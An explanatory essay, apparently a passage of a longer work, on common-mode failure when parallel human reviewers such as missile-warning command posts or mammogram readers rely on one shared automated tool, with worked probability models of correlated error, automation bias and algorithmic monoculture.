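# Common-mode failure when parallel human analysts rely on shared automated tools

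## Parallel reviewers, shared tools and the meaning of common-mode failure

Common-mode failure occurs when several safeguards fail together, in the same way, because of one shared cause. The term comes from engineering, where it describes machinery whose backups turn out to depend on a single part, but it also applies to groups of people. Organisations that fear a catastrophic mistake often give the same event to several people or teams, called parallel cells, and ask each for its own judgment. For example, two radiologists read the same breast X-ray, a second examiner repeats a fingerprint comparison, and several military command centres assess the same report of a missile launch. If one cell misses an error, another should catch it.

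Parallel review works only to the extent that the cells err on different cases, and a shared tool can make them err on the same ones. A shared tool is any automated source that more than one cell uses, such as a merged data feed, a classifier (a program that sorts events into categories), a ranking or a decision aid. The machine assessment is the tool's own conclusion about the event, such as a label or a score. If the machine assessment is wrong and every cell relies on it, three reviews may be worth little more than one. The effective number of reviewers, which measures this loss, is the number of fully independent reviewers who would be worth as much as the correlated ones.

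### Who assesses a possible missile attack

The most detailed public description of the American system is *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators to the Senate Armed Services Committee after false alarms that June. It lists four command posts: NORAD, the joint U.S.-Canadian aerospace defence command in Colorado; the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and that centre's alternate at Fort Ritchie, Maryland.

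The posts had different jobs. NORAD's commander judged whether an event threatened North America. SAC had to get its bomber crews ready to escape before an attack reached them. The Pentagon centre convened three levels of telephone conference in which the posts compared their information. A missile display conference involved the duty officers. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have brought in the President, but nobody had convened one by October 1980. Most of the work was ruling out threats. In 1979 the posts held 1,544 routine display conferences, and another 78 on detections that might have threatened the continent.

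How independently the four command posts reviewed data depended on the sensor. The infrared satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which watched for submarine-launched missiles, sent their data directly to all four posts, so four sets of officers evaluated the same readings at once. NORAD also sent its analysis of those readings to the other three posts, which could compare it with their own. Data from every other sensor went only to NORAD, which sent the other three its results, so all four posts relied on a single analysis.

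The names and duties have since changed. In *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, Cortino and Murphy (2026) describe the Pentagon centre as the main hub supporting the President, the defence secretary and the Chairman. U.S. Strategic Command (STRATCOM), SAC's successor in the nuclear role, runs a Global Operations Center near Omaha. American service members, civilians and Canadians staff a Missile Warning Center around the clock at Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. The center operates on behalf of U.S. Space Command, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Missile Warning Center Fact Sheet* (2022).

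A 2011 STRATCOM instruction, summarised in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026), gives the clearest account of what each centre is meant to add, though it may no longer be in force. NORAD's commander assesses attacks on North America only. Regional commanders report on attacks in their own areas. STRATCOM assesses attacks on American spacecraft and nuclear detonations in space, and takes over from any other command that cannot make its assessment. On paper, then, STRATCOM is more a backup for the other commands than a second opinion on their assessments.

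*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), an outside expert's account, gives a timeline in which satellites detect a Russian launch within a minute and immediately send the data to early-warning teams at NORAD, STRATCOM, the Pentagon centre and its alternate. By minute four, the NORAD and STRATCOM teams must each report no, medium or high confidence that North America faces a nuclear missile threat. If Blair is right, these teams are two fully parallel cells, each with about three minutes to assess the same satellite data. The system uses both satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket motor, and ground radars, which track the missile itself, for confirmation, but on Blair's timeline the radars detect intercontinental missiles only after minute ten.

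Most users receive the satellite data only after one more shared step, data fusion, which is the automated merging of several sensor or intelligence feeds into one picture. In the 2011 instruction, a single control station at Buckley, Colorado, merges the data from the infrared satellites, with a second site as backup. The station sends its event reports over both the strategic network and a separate one for regional commanders so, as Hayes concludes, a problem with data quality there could affect both.

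Senators Hart and Goldwater asked officials whether one command should both assess an attack and manage the response. Everyone they asked wanted the two kept apart. The senators agreed and recommended separation, but noted in 1980 that their conclusion was intuitive and that there had been little or no formal research on the question.

### The engineering origin

Engineers call spare capacity of this kind redundancy. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) traces its modern form to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1956 was trying to build a reliable computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. He proposed sending the same information to several identical machines and accepting the result most of them produced, so the group could be reliable even if each machine was not. A majority vote corrects random faults inside the machines, but not a fault in the information they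 all receive. Several command posts reading one satellite feed are exposed to this second kind of fault.

Redundancy also let engineers claim levels of safety that nobody could test. If a part fails once in 10,000 trials, two such parts should fail together once in 100 million, and an engineer can calculate that figure without running 100 million trials. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the parts are independent, meaning that the failure of one does not change the chance that the other fails.

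The DC-10 airliner is the standard example of how that goes wrong. It had three hydraulic systems, which used pressurized fluid to move the control surfaces. Each had its own pumps and fluid reserves, and their power sources differed in design. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded in flight. The two remaining engines still gave plenty of thrust, but fragments of the tail engine tore into the fuselage and cut all three hydraulic systems. The crew steered by varying the power of the engines, attempted a landing and saved some of the passengers. Downer writes that they had no training for the situation because the aviation community had regarded it as impossible. Despite their separate pumps, fluid and power sources, all three systems were within reach of shrapnel from a single engine.

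### Where cells can share a cause

Command centres share several layers between an event and a verdict, and a fault in any of them can reach every cell of analysts. In an invented case, a gas pipeline ruptures and burns in a field a few kilometres from a foreign missile base. Nobody has launched anything. Three cells in three buildings, with no contact between them, must decide whether a satellite has detected a launch. In the table, one fault occurs at a time and everything else works.

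| Layer | The fault | What all three cells get |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The infrared detector has drifted and overstates the heat of the fire | A reading as bright as a rocket motor |
| Data fusion | The software joins the fire to an aircraft that a radar tracked in the same minute | One hot object that seems to move |
| Classifier | The program learned from many launches and almost no pipeline fires | The label "missile", with a score of 94 per cent |
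| Decision aid | The program that lists possible explanations has no entry for industrial fires | A short list on which every candidate is a missile |
| Display | The screen shows every score above 50 per cent in the same solid red | A red alarm for an event that the classifier scored at 55 |
| Training | One course taught all the analysts that steady heat near this base means a launch | Sound data, which everyone misreads in the same way |
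| Procedure | One checklist demands a verdict in two minutes, and the radar needs ten | A deadline that falls before the correcting evidence |

Putting the analysts in three separate buildings protects against none of these faults, and the remedy depends on the layer where the fault occurs. An analyst can correct the display fault in seconds by checking the actual score behind the red screen. The sensor fault requires a different sensor, however carefully the analysts think about the satellite's reading. More copies of the classifier would only repeat the same label. The Ariane 5 rocket carried a backup guidance computer identical to the main one, and on its first flight in 1996 both shut down within milliseconds of each other because they encountered a number too large for their software.

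Training and procedure are the layers that a system diagram is most likely to omit, because they don't physically connect the cells. Diagrams of hardware miss such links too. Downer recounts a multiple engine failure on a Lockheed L-1011 in which the only link between the faults was the mechanics, who had serviced all three engines and refitted the oil lines on each without the rings that stop leaks.

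Real faults also spread from one tool to the next. If a detector drifts, its error passes through the fusion software to the classifier, and an analyst may see that one error as three pieces of evidence. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) treats this as a central concern about linked AI models in and around nuclear command, because a small error in one model could grow as other systems build on it.

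### Agreement, separate work and separate errors

Three cells can return the same verdict without being right and without having copied from one another. Suppose two reviewers sort events into "threat" and "no threat", each is right on 95 cases in 100, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on about 90 cases in 100, because both will usually be right, and they will be wrong together on about one case in 400. Now suppose two other reviewers repeat the output of a tool that is right on 70 cases in 100. They will agree every time and be wrong together on 30 cases in 100. A manager can therefore learn very little from the rate of agreement until someone compares the verdicts with the truth.

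Two reviewers work independently if neither has conferred with the other or seen the other's notes. A supervisor can arrange this by putting them in separate rooms and restricting phone calls. Their errors are independent if knowing that one reviewer got a case wrong doesn't change the odds that the other did. Error correlation is the degree to which two reviewers or tools tend to be wrong on the same cases, beyond what chance predicts.

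The three cells in the pipeline case worked independently and made the same error. A shared tool can cause this, but so can cases that are hard for everybody. Downer gives the example of engines built to swallow four-pound birds, which will struggle with a twenty-pound swan however much their designs differ. A faint tumour is similarly hard for radiologists. Reviewers' errors are therefore somewhat correlated before anyone installs a tool, and the useful question is how much correlation the tool adds.

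Finding out whether parallel reviewers make the same mistakes requires cases with known outcomes. Hospitals have such cases because a missed cancer is usually discovered later. Missile warning centres have them only for false alarms. Their staff have dismissed thousands of harmless detections and can check how the centres did on those, but there has never been a nuclear missile attack on the United States that could show whether the centres would all miss it.

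Shared errors do further harm when a procedure relies on disagreement to detect mistakes. In double reading, two readers interpret the same medical image. If they disagree, a rule determines how to settle the disagreement, which may involve arbitration by a third person or a panel. If both readers miss a tumour, they agree, so the case does not go to arbitration.

### How a tool's error becomes a reviewer's error

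A wrong machine assessment can mislead a reviewer only if the reviewer takes it into account. Psychologists have names for the ways people let such assessments influence them, and for one way they fail to check on each other.

Anchoring is the tendency to judge something closer to a value one has already seen. An analyst who has seen "94 per cent" on the screen might rate the pipeline fire at 80, when a colleague who never saw the score would have said 30.

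Automation bias goes further than anchoring because analysts rely on a machine's output instead of searching for and weighing the evidence themselves. An analyst with automation bias reads the label and never opens the infrared image, while an anchored analyst does look at it. This difference affects the choice of remedy, since asking people to look harder can help only those who are not looking. Shanahan uses the term for a general tendency to over-trust machines and expects it to be worst in a crisis, when time is short and the signs are ambiguous.

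Automation bias produces two kinds of error. An omission error is missing an event because the machine did not flag it, as when a baggage screener passes a knife because the software drew no box around it. A commission error is following the machine's wrong output despite contradictory information, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine on a false fire warning even though the temperature gauge reads normal. In missile warning, an omission error would mean missing an attack, and a commission error would mean raising a false alarm.

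Social loafing is working less hard at a task because others share responsibility for it. It can happen without automation, as when the second reader of a scan skims it because a colleague has already read it. A shared tool may well encourage loafing by seeming like another colleague.

Two designs directly target the machine's influence on reviewers. In a judge-first design, the reviewer records a judgment before seeing the machine assessment, so there is no score to anchor on. In an unaided cell, reviewers never see the machine assessment. Neither design protects against a drifting detector, because even the unaided cell still looks at the detector's data.

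### Why more reviewers can mean less safety

If cells share faults, adding another may be wasteful, and the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that it can also do harm. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials moved quickly to post more guards at nuclear power plants and weapons facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that the extra guards could increase the risk they were meant to reduce. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, sets out the three parts of the argument with examples.

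New safeguards add safety only if they are independent of the old ones, and they seldom are, because common-mode faults can affect both. Norman cites the DC-10's hydraulic lines as an example. This lack of independence alone would make an extra reviewer useless at worst. Adding one becomes harmful when the organisation multiplies the reviewers' error rates as though they were independent and then relies on the result.

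Shirking is social loafing inside a safety system. The more people check something, the less thoroughly each of them checks it. Norman's example is the Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed its switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the craft. Norman suspects that the error survived partly because there were so many reviewers, but nobody can test this by repeating the review with fewer. In a warning centre, a duty officer might similarly only glance at the raw data because they assume NORAD has already checked it.

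The last part of the argument is overcompensation, in which people who believe a system has become safer take more risks with it. Norman says that drivers with seat belts drive faster, and that operators run a machine past its first limit because a second one will stop it. A commander who trusts four centres to catch any false alarm might accept a more sensitive detector or a shorter deadline than one with a single centre, and so use up the safety margin the extra centres were supposed to provide.

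A second guard or a third command centre may still be worth adding, but the benefit depends on what the newcomer shares with those already there and on how everyone behaves afterwards. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, built Sagan's three mechanisms into a simulation of a simple security system and added guards one after another. Common-mode error could make the system less secure as it grew. Shirking wasted effort and made the common-mode problem worse, but overcompensation did not make the system backfire. A simulation of this kind can test whether the reasoning is consistent, but only observing people at work can establish how strongly real guards or analysts shirk.

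## How a shared tool changes the odds that every reviewer is wrong

When reviewers tend to err on the same cases, multiplying their error rates understates the chance that all of them are wrong. Probability theory offers several ways to correct this estimate. Under these corrections, a good shared tool can make each reviewer and the majority decision more accurate, while also making it more likely that all the reviewers are wrong at once.

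### The effective number of reviewers

Suppose that n cells each estimate a number, such as the probability that a satellite has detected a launch, and their commander averages the estimates. Each estimate is off by a random amount, and the average squared error, called the variance, is σ². If the cells' errors are unrelated, overestimates and underestimates partly cancel, and the variance of the commander's average is σ²/n.

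Correlated errors cancel less. Let ρ be the error correlation between any two cells, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err by the same amount. The variance of the sum of the estimates contains n terms of σ², one for each cell, and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each cell paired with each of the others. The average is the sum divided by n, so its variance is the variance of the sum divided by n²:

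variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

A group of m independent cells would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

effective number of reviewers = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, three cells are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and ten cells are equivalent to 1.8. The upper limit is 1/ρ, which here is 2, however many cells are added. Reducing the correlation among the original three from 0.5 to 0.2 would make them equivalent to 2.1 independent cells, which is more than adding cells could achieve with ρ still at 0.5.

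The formula applies to averages of unbiased estimates. It doesn't account for a constant shared bias, such as the error from a detector that overstates every reading by the same amount, which averaging doesn't reduce. It also doesn't give the probability that every cell reaches the wrong verdict, which depends on more than the correlation between pairs.

### Beta factors and dependence levels

Engineers often model joint failure with a single number, the beta factor, which is the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables all its duplicates. If three alarms each fail 10 per cent of the time and the beta factor is 10 per cent, a shared cause disables all three 1 per cent of the time. Their separate failures, at about 9 per cent each, coincide only 0.07 per cent of the time. All three therefore fail about 1.07 per cent of the time, more than ten times the 0.1 per cent expected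 if the alarms failed independently. Adding a fourth alarm would reduce only the 0.07 per cent, because the shared cause would disable the fourth alarm too.

For human checkers, the classic method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). It comes from Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). THERP has five levels of dependence between one person's action and the next person's, each with a formula for the chance that the second person errs if the first has. In the table, N is the second person's error rate when working independently. The last two columns set N at 10 per cent, and the final column assumes three people in a row, each dependent on the one before.

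| Dependence | Formula | Second person errs, given that the first did | All three err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 10% | 0.10% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 14.5% | 0.21% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 22.9% | 0.52% |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 55% | 3.0% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

The formulas set a minimum for the share of the first person's mistakes that the second person misses. Even a checker who never errs when working alone would miss half of them at high dependence and one in seven at moderate dependence.

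These fractions are rough. In *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, Yang and Park criticise how the handbook's values were set and aim to improve them with measurements. The NRC has since developed a method that examines how the first failure changes the situation in which later people act. For parallel cells, this is more useful than picking one of five levels, because it requires the analyst to identify what the cells share.

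### Three cells and one tool

Suppose three unaided cells each misjudge 10 per cent of events, and their errors are independent. All three are wrong on 0.1³ = 0.1 per cent of events. A majority is wrong if exactly two cells err, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do, so the majority is wrong on 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8 per cent of events.

Now all three receive the same machine assessment, which is wrong on 2 per cent of events. When the tool is right, each cell still errs 2 per cent of the time. When the tool is wrong, each cell errs 60 per cent of the time, because people often follow it. (The 60 per cent is an assumption, and only experiments can supply a real figure.) Apart from the tool's influence, the cells err independently. Each cell's error rate is now

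0.98 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.60 = 3.2 per cent

This is less than a third of what it was. For the joint errors, the two kinds of event need separate sums. When the tool is right, all three cells err 0.02³ = 0.0008 per cent of the time and a majority errs 0.12 per cent of the time. When it is wrong, all three err 0.6³ = 21.6 per cent of the time and a majority errs 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 64.8 per cent of the time. Weighting each by how often it occurs gives

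all three wrong = 0.98 × 0.000008 + 0.02 × 0.216 = 0.43 per cent

majority wrong = 0.98 × 0.0012 + 0.02 × 0.648 = 1.4 per cent

The tool has halved the majority's error rate but more than quadrupled the rate of unanimous error. Almost every unanimous error now occurs on the 2 per cent of events that the tool gets wrong.

If one cell stops using the tool, it goes back to erring on 10 per cent of events, whether the tool is right or wrong about them. All three cells are then wrong on 0.98 × 0.02² × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.6² × 0.1 = 0.076 per cent of events. A majority is wrong if both aided cells err, or if one of them errs along with the unaided cell. That happens 0.43 per cent of the time when the tool is right and 40.8 per cent of the time when it is wrong, or 1.24 per cent overall. The unanimous and majority error rates are both lower than when all three cells used the tool.

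These figures assume that the unaided cell finds the events the tool gets wrong no harder than any others, which is optimistic because a faint or unusual signal may confuse people as well as software. Suppose the unaided cell errs on 40 per cent of the events that the tool gets wrong. To keep its average error rate at 10 per cent, it must err on (0.10 − 0.02 × 0.40) / 0.98 = 9.4 per cent of the rest. All three cells are then wrong on 0.29 per cent of events, and a majority are wrong on 1.5 per cent.

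| Arrangement | Majority wrong | All three wrong | Cells disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three unaided cells | 2.8% | 0.10% | 27.0% |
| Three cells sharing the tool | 1.4% | 0.43% | 7.2% |
| Two with the tool, one unaided | 1.24% | 0.076% | 14.9% |
| The same, but the unaided cell also struggles where the tool fails | 1.5% | 0.29% | 14.2% |

The best arrangement depends on the decision rule. If one cell's warning is enough to raise the alarm, the organisation misses an attack only when all three cells miss it. Leaving one cell unaided then cuts missed attacks by more than 80 per cent, from 0.43 to 0.076 per cent of attacks. But a single mistaken cell can also cause a false alarm. If the same error rates apply to false alarms, the unaided cell roughly doubles their frequency, from 7.6 to 15 per cent of harmless events. If all three cells must agree before anyone raises the alarm, leaving one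 unaided instead reduces false alarms and increases missed attacks.

An unaided cell is less clearly useful under majority rule, because it is less accurate than the aided cells on the 98 per cent of events that the tool gets right. Any benefit must come from the other 2 per cent. On these figures, it lowers the majority's error rate only if it errs on fewer than about 30 per cent of the events that the tool gets wrong. It lowers the rate of unanimous error if it errs on fewer than about 60 per cent of those events, which is the aided cells' error rate on them.

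The effective number of reviewers overstates the protection provided by the three cells that share a tool. Their errors have a pairwise correlation of about 0.22, so the formula counts them as 2.1 independent cells. But three independent cells with the same accuracy would all be wrong on 0.003 per cent of events. The cells that share a tool are all wrong about 140 times as often, which is the rate expected from roughly 1.6 independent cells. A modest correlation can accompany a large risk that all reviewers are wrong if it comes from a few events on which everyone tends to fail.

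A shared tool also makes agreement weaker evidence that a verdict is right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) studies what a user can infer from several advisers' votes without knowing the answer. If K independent advisers are each right with probability p and wrong with probability q, a unanimous verdict is right with probability 1 / (1 + (q/p)^K). For the three unaided cells, one unanimous verdict in 730 is wrong. The three aided cells agree on 93 per cent of events, compared with 73 per cent for the unaided cells, but one in 214 of their unanimous verdicts is wrong. With one unaided cell, and the optimistic assumption about hard cases, about one unanimous verdict in 1,100 is wrong.

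### One person and one machine

To work out how several cells fail together, we first need to know how one person's errors depend on the machine's. The standard treatment is *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, by Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) of City University in London. They studied a program that marks suspicious features on breast X-rays for a reader, who then decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. They modelled one kind of failure, in which the reader does not recall a patient who has cancer.

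The designers meant the reader to examine the films before looking at the program's marks. The system would then overlook a tumour only if both the program and the reader missed it. Multiplying their average miss rates would give the wrong chance of this, because some tumours are hard for both. The correct figure is that product plus the covariance of the two rates, which is positive if the program and the reader tend to miss the same tumours. A program that is poor overall but good at finding the tumours people miss would make the covariance negative, and could be more useful than a program that is better overall but tends to miss the same tumours people do.

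Strigini and colleagues doubted that readers would keep to this procedure, or that a reader who had seen the marks would judge the films as before. They therefore used a model that allows the machine to influence the person in any way:

P(person fails) = P(person fails | machine right) × P(machine right) + P(person fails | machine wrong) × P(machine wrong)

The vertical bar means "given that". The sum that produced 3.2 per cent for each aided cell is this equation with numbers in it. Let t be the difference between the person's two failure rates. The equation then becomes

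P(person fails) = P(person fails | machine right) + P(machine wrong) × t

If t is 0, the person does equally well whether the machine is right or wrong. If t is 1, the person is right exactly when the machine is. In the three-cell example, t is 0.60 − 0.02 = 0.58. Even a perfect tool would leave each of those cells wrong 2 per cent of the time, because improving the machine does not lower the person's error rate when the machine is right.

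The value of t varies from case to case. A second example, invented by Strigini and colleagues with realistic orders of magnitude, shows why this matters. Nine-tenths of the cancers are easy and the rest are difficult. The machine misses 7 per cent of the easy cancers, and readers miss 14 per cent of them when the machine is right and 18 per cent when it is wrong. The machine misses 41 per cent of the difficult cancers, and readers miss 40 per cent of them when it is right and 90 per cent when it is wrong. Overall, readers miss 18.9 per cent of cancers. Making the machine ten times better on the easy cancers lowers that only to 18.7 per cent, because readers barely relied on it for those. The same improvement on the rarer, difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1 per cent.

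Calculating with the machine's average miss rate and the average t therefore underestimates how many cancers readers miss. In this example, it gives 17.5 per cent instead of 18.9, because the machine fails most on the cases where readers depend on it most. An organisation could make the same mistake by testing a warning tool mainly on routine events and assuming that the results hold for unusual ones.

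Even a large measured t doesn't prove that the machine changed anyone's mind. As Strigini and colleagues point out, if a category mixes clear cases with obscure ones, the person and the machine may both succeed on the clear ones and fail on the obscure ones without either influencing the other. Separating influence from shared difficulty requires sorting the cases more finely, and perhaps more data than anyone can collect.

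People may also rely more on a tool after it improves. Suppose engineers halve the tool's error rate in the three-cell example, from 2 per cent to 1, and each cell comes to trust it more, so that it repeats 80 per cent of the tool's errors instead of 60. Each cell is then wrong 2.8 per cent of the time instead of 3.2, but all three are wrong together 0.51 per cent of the time instead of 0.43. Strigini and colleagues note that this adaptation might be weaker in cancer screening, because cancers are rare and the program seldom misses one, so readers might not notice that it had improved. Analysts in a warning centre have even less chance to notice, because they have never seen a nuclear attack and so have never seen the software miss one.

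### Cases that are hard for everyone

People who share no tool can still all be wrong about the same case if it is hard for all of them. The mathematics comes from software engineering, where some designers of critical systems have several teams write the same program separately, then run all the versions and take a majority vote. The hope was that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why working separately does not guarantee this.

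Their model starts from the idea that some inputs are harder to program for than others. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on a particular input. For any single input, the versions fail independently of each other, since the teams never met. But θ is high for some inputs and low for others. The chance that two versions both fail on an input is θ², and averaging over all inputs gives

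P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the probability of joint failure obtained by multiplying the versions' individual failure probabilities. The variance is positive unless every input is equally hard, so separately built versions fail together more often than independence implies, even though no team copied another and no single fault links them.

The same reasoning applies to analysts. Suppose an unaided cell still errs on 10 per cent of events, but 90 per cent of events are easy, with an error rate of 5 per cent, and 10 per cent are hard, with an error rate of 55 per cent. Two cells in separate buildings are then both wrong on 3.25 per cent of events, compared with 1 per cent if their errors were independent. Three cells are all wrong on 1.7 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent. The tool in the earlier example, with its 0.43 per cent of unanimous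 errors, would greatly improve on that. Whether a shared tool increases or reduces joint failure therefore depends on how often the cells fail together without it. An organisation that assumes its unaided analysts err independently will get that comparison wrong.

Eckhardt and Lee also derived a condition for several versions to be better than one. Voting helps on inputs that fewer than half of the versions get wrong, and hurts on the others. Whenever their tool fails, each aided cell errs 60 per cent of the time, so voting hurts and the majority errs 64.8 per cent of the time.

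One remedy is to have the teams work in different ways. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the model to versions that teams build by different methods, so that an input can be hard for one method and easy for another. A covariance between the two difficulties then replaces the variance in the formula. Using different methods reduces joint failure, and can bring it below the level that independence predicts if each method is strong where the other is weak. An unaided cell, or a cell with a different tool, uses a different method in this sense, but how different the methods are in practice has to be measured.

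### Shared evidence sets a ceiling

Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem concerns majority votes on yes-or-no questions. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and the voters' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. The later survey *Jury theorems* rejects this conclusion about very large groups for almost all real applications, even as an approximation.

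Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that Condorcet's model in effect gives each juror a separate clue about the defendant, while real jurors all hear the same evidence. If an innocent person's hair blows onto a crime scene, every juror learns of the hair, and adding more jurors provides no new evidence. The same problem applies directly to command posts with one data feed.

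Their argument has three premises. The first is that the defendant's guilt or innocence affects the votes only through the evidence. The second is that, given the evidence, the jurors make independent mistakes in interpreting it. Condorcet's stronger assumption, that votes are independent given the truth alone, fails here. If an observer knows that the defendant is guilty and sees ten jurors vote to acquit, the observer should suspect that the evidence is misleading, and so expect the eleventh juror to acquit too.

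The third premise, competence, is that each juror has a better than even chance of reaching the ideal interpretation of the evidence, which is the one a perfect observer would reach without knowing the truth. This interpretation will be wrong if the evidence is misleading.

A larger jury is therefore more likely to reach the ideal interpretation, but the probability that its majority is right can only approach the probability that the evidence is not misleading. If the evidence points the right way in 95 per cent of cases and each juror interprets it ideally 80 per cent of the time, one juror is right 77 per cent of the time, a majority of three 86 per cent and a majority of eleven 94 per cent, and no jury of any size can exceed 95 per cent. Dietrich and List's model lowers Condorcet's limit, whereas most earlier models in which jurors follow opinion leaders kept that limit and only slowed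 the approach to it.

They also showed that a unanimous verdict may fail to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt, however large the jury. The problem is worse when the event is rare. Suppose only one suspicious detection in 10,000 is a real attack, and the data point to the right answer 95 per cent of the time, for both attacks and false alarms. If a thousand skilled analysts study those data and all call a detection an attack, the chance that they are right is only about one in 500. Adding more analysts of the same data could not raise that chance, although data from a different sensor could.

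The third premise is the weakest when a shared tool is involved. In the pipeline fire, the infrared image might be enough for an ideal observer to reject the label "missile", so the evidence as a whole is not misleading. The analysts go wrong because the label distracts them. If more than half follow it, they no longer have a better than even chance of interpreting the evidence well, and adding analysts makes the majority less reliable. In the three-cell example, where each cell repeats 60 per cent of the tool's errors, the majority's error rate falls from 1.41 per cent with three cells to 1.37 with five, then rises to 1.42 with seven. As more cells are added, it approaches the tool's own error rate of 2 per cent, because the majority of a very large group in effect repeats the tool's answer.

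### One algorithm for many deciders

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sensible cells may choose to share a tool even when sharing it harms the group. Algorithmic monoculture is the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers, named after the farming practice of planting a single crop.

In the model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The human rankings are independent of each other. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

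The theorem needs two conditions. The first is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each one's top choice is still better on average than its second choice. The second is that a firm choosing after its competitor does better if the competitor's ranking is less accurate, because better people remain. If both hold, then for any level of human accuracy, there is an algorithm more accurate than the humans that each firm will prefer to use whatever the other does, even though the combined quality of the two hires would be higher if both firms used humans.

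The proof begins with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the humans. If both firms use it, the one that chooses second gets the algorithm's second choice. With its own ranking it would often get a first choice, so it does better by ranking independently. Suppose the algorithm then improves gradually until a firm whose competitor uses it does equally well with either ranking. At that point, the total value of the two hires when both firms use the algorithm equals that of a first hire chosen by humans plus a second hire chosen by humans after the algorithm has taken someone. If both firms used humans, the total would be higher, because the second firm would choose after a less accurate competitor and find better people left. If the algorithm is slightly better than this, both firms will choose it and end up worse off than if both had used humans. A much more accurate algorithm could still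 make them better off, since the theorem shows only that some harmful algorithms exist.

Raghavan later co-wrote a partial defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), which examines three objections. The first is that a shared algorithm shuts the same people out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan answer that the number of jobs is fixed, so the same number of candidates goes without a job whether the algorithms are shared or independent. The second is that monoculture leaves candidates too little room to improve their chances, or too much room to game the system. They find considerations on both sides. They take more seriously the third objection, that independent algorithms bring in more information and try out more of the options that a single algorithm would ignore.

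Their main reply to the third objection is an ensemble, a single algorithm that combines all the separate ones. In their simulation of hiring from 1,000 candidates, an ensemble that averaged the firms' independent estimates chose the best people, separate algorithms came close behind, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. They concede that such an ensemble may be impractical to build, and note that the case for separate algorithms assumes that errors are independent, which is unlikely for either people or software.

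The answer about fixed numbers of jobs does not carry over to parallel cells, because cells that assess one event are not competing for a limited supply of verdicts, and all of them can reject the same true warning. Hedden and Raghavan allow that monoculture would exclude more people where awards are not exclusive, as when several film juries can all honour the same actor, and they leave medicine and criminal justice to future work. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem does not carry over directly either, because its harm comes from two firms wanting the same person. The clash of incentives does carry over. In the three-cell example, adopting the tool cuts each cell's error rate from 10 per cent to 3.2 per cent, so a manager who grades cells one at a time would approve it for all of them, and unanimous error would quadruple.

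The better argument for sharing is that an ensemble pools every source, and few methods give a more accurate single estimate. But to notice when that estimate is wrong, someone has to form a judgment independently of the pool.

Giving each cell its own classifier may not solve the problem if every classifier learns from the same examples. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study conjunctive error, in which several models are all wrong about the same case. Retraining on the same data with new random choices can produce a model that avoids errors caused by the earlier random choices, but it will not fill the gaps in the data that cause other errors.

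In the worst case, making joint failure rarer provably requires more data, and the amount grows in proportion to the logarithm of the reduction. Suppose engineers draw training examples for a missile-warning classifier from events of which one in 1,000 is a pipeline fire. A set of 1,000 examples has a 37 per cent chance of containing no such fire, and every model trained on it may then classify the next fire as a missile. To bring that chance below 0.1 per cent, the engineers would need about 7,000 examples, however many separate models they trained.

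## Experiments on how machine output sways a single reviewer

The three-cell example assumed that each reviewer errs on 60 per cent of the events the tool gets wrong. Psychologists can measure the actual rate by planting mistakes in an aid and recording how people respond. The results range from almost no effect to people repeating most of the mistakes, depending on the task, the person and the kind of mistake.

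### Planted mistakes in a simulated cockpit

In *Automation*, a 1990s report to NASA, Skitka asked whether people with an aid miss events they would have noticed without one. Eighty students flew simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed another if a gauge entered its red zone. Half also had an automated monitor, which announced these events and gave instructions for responding.

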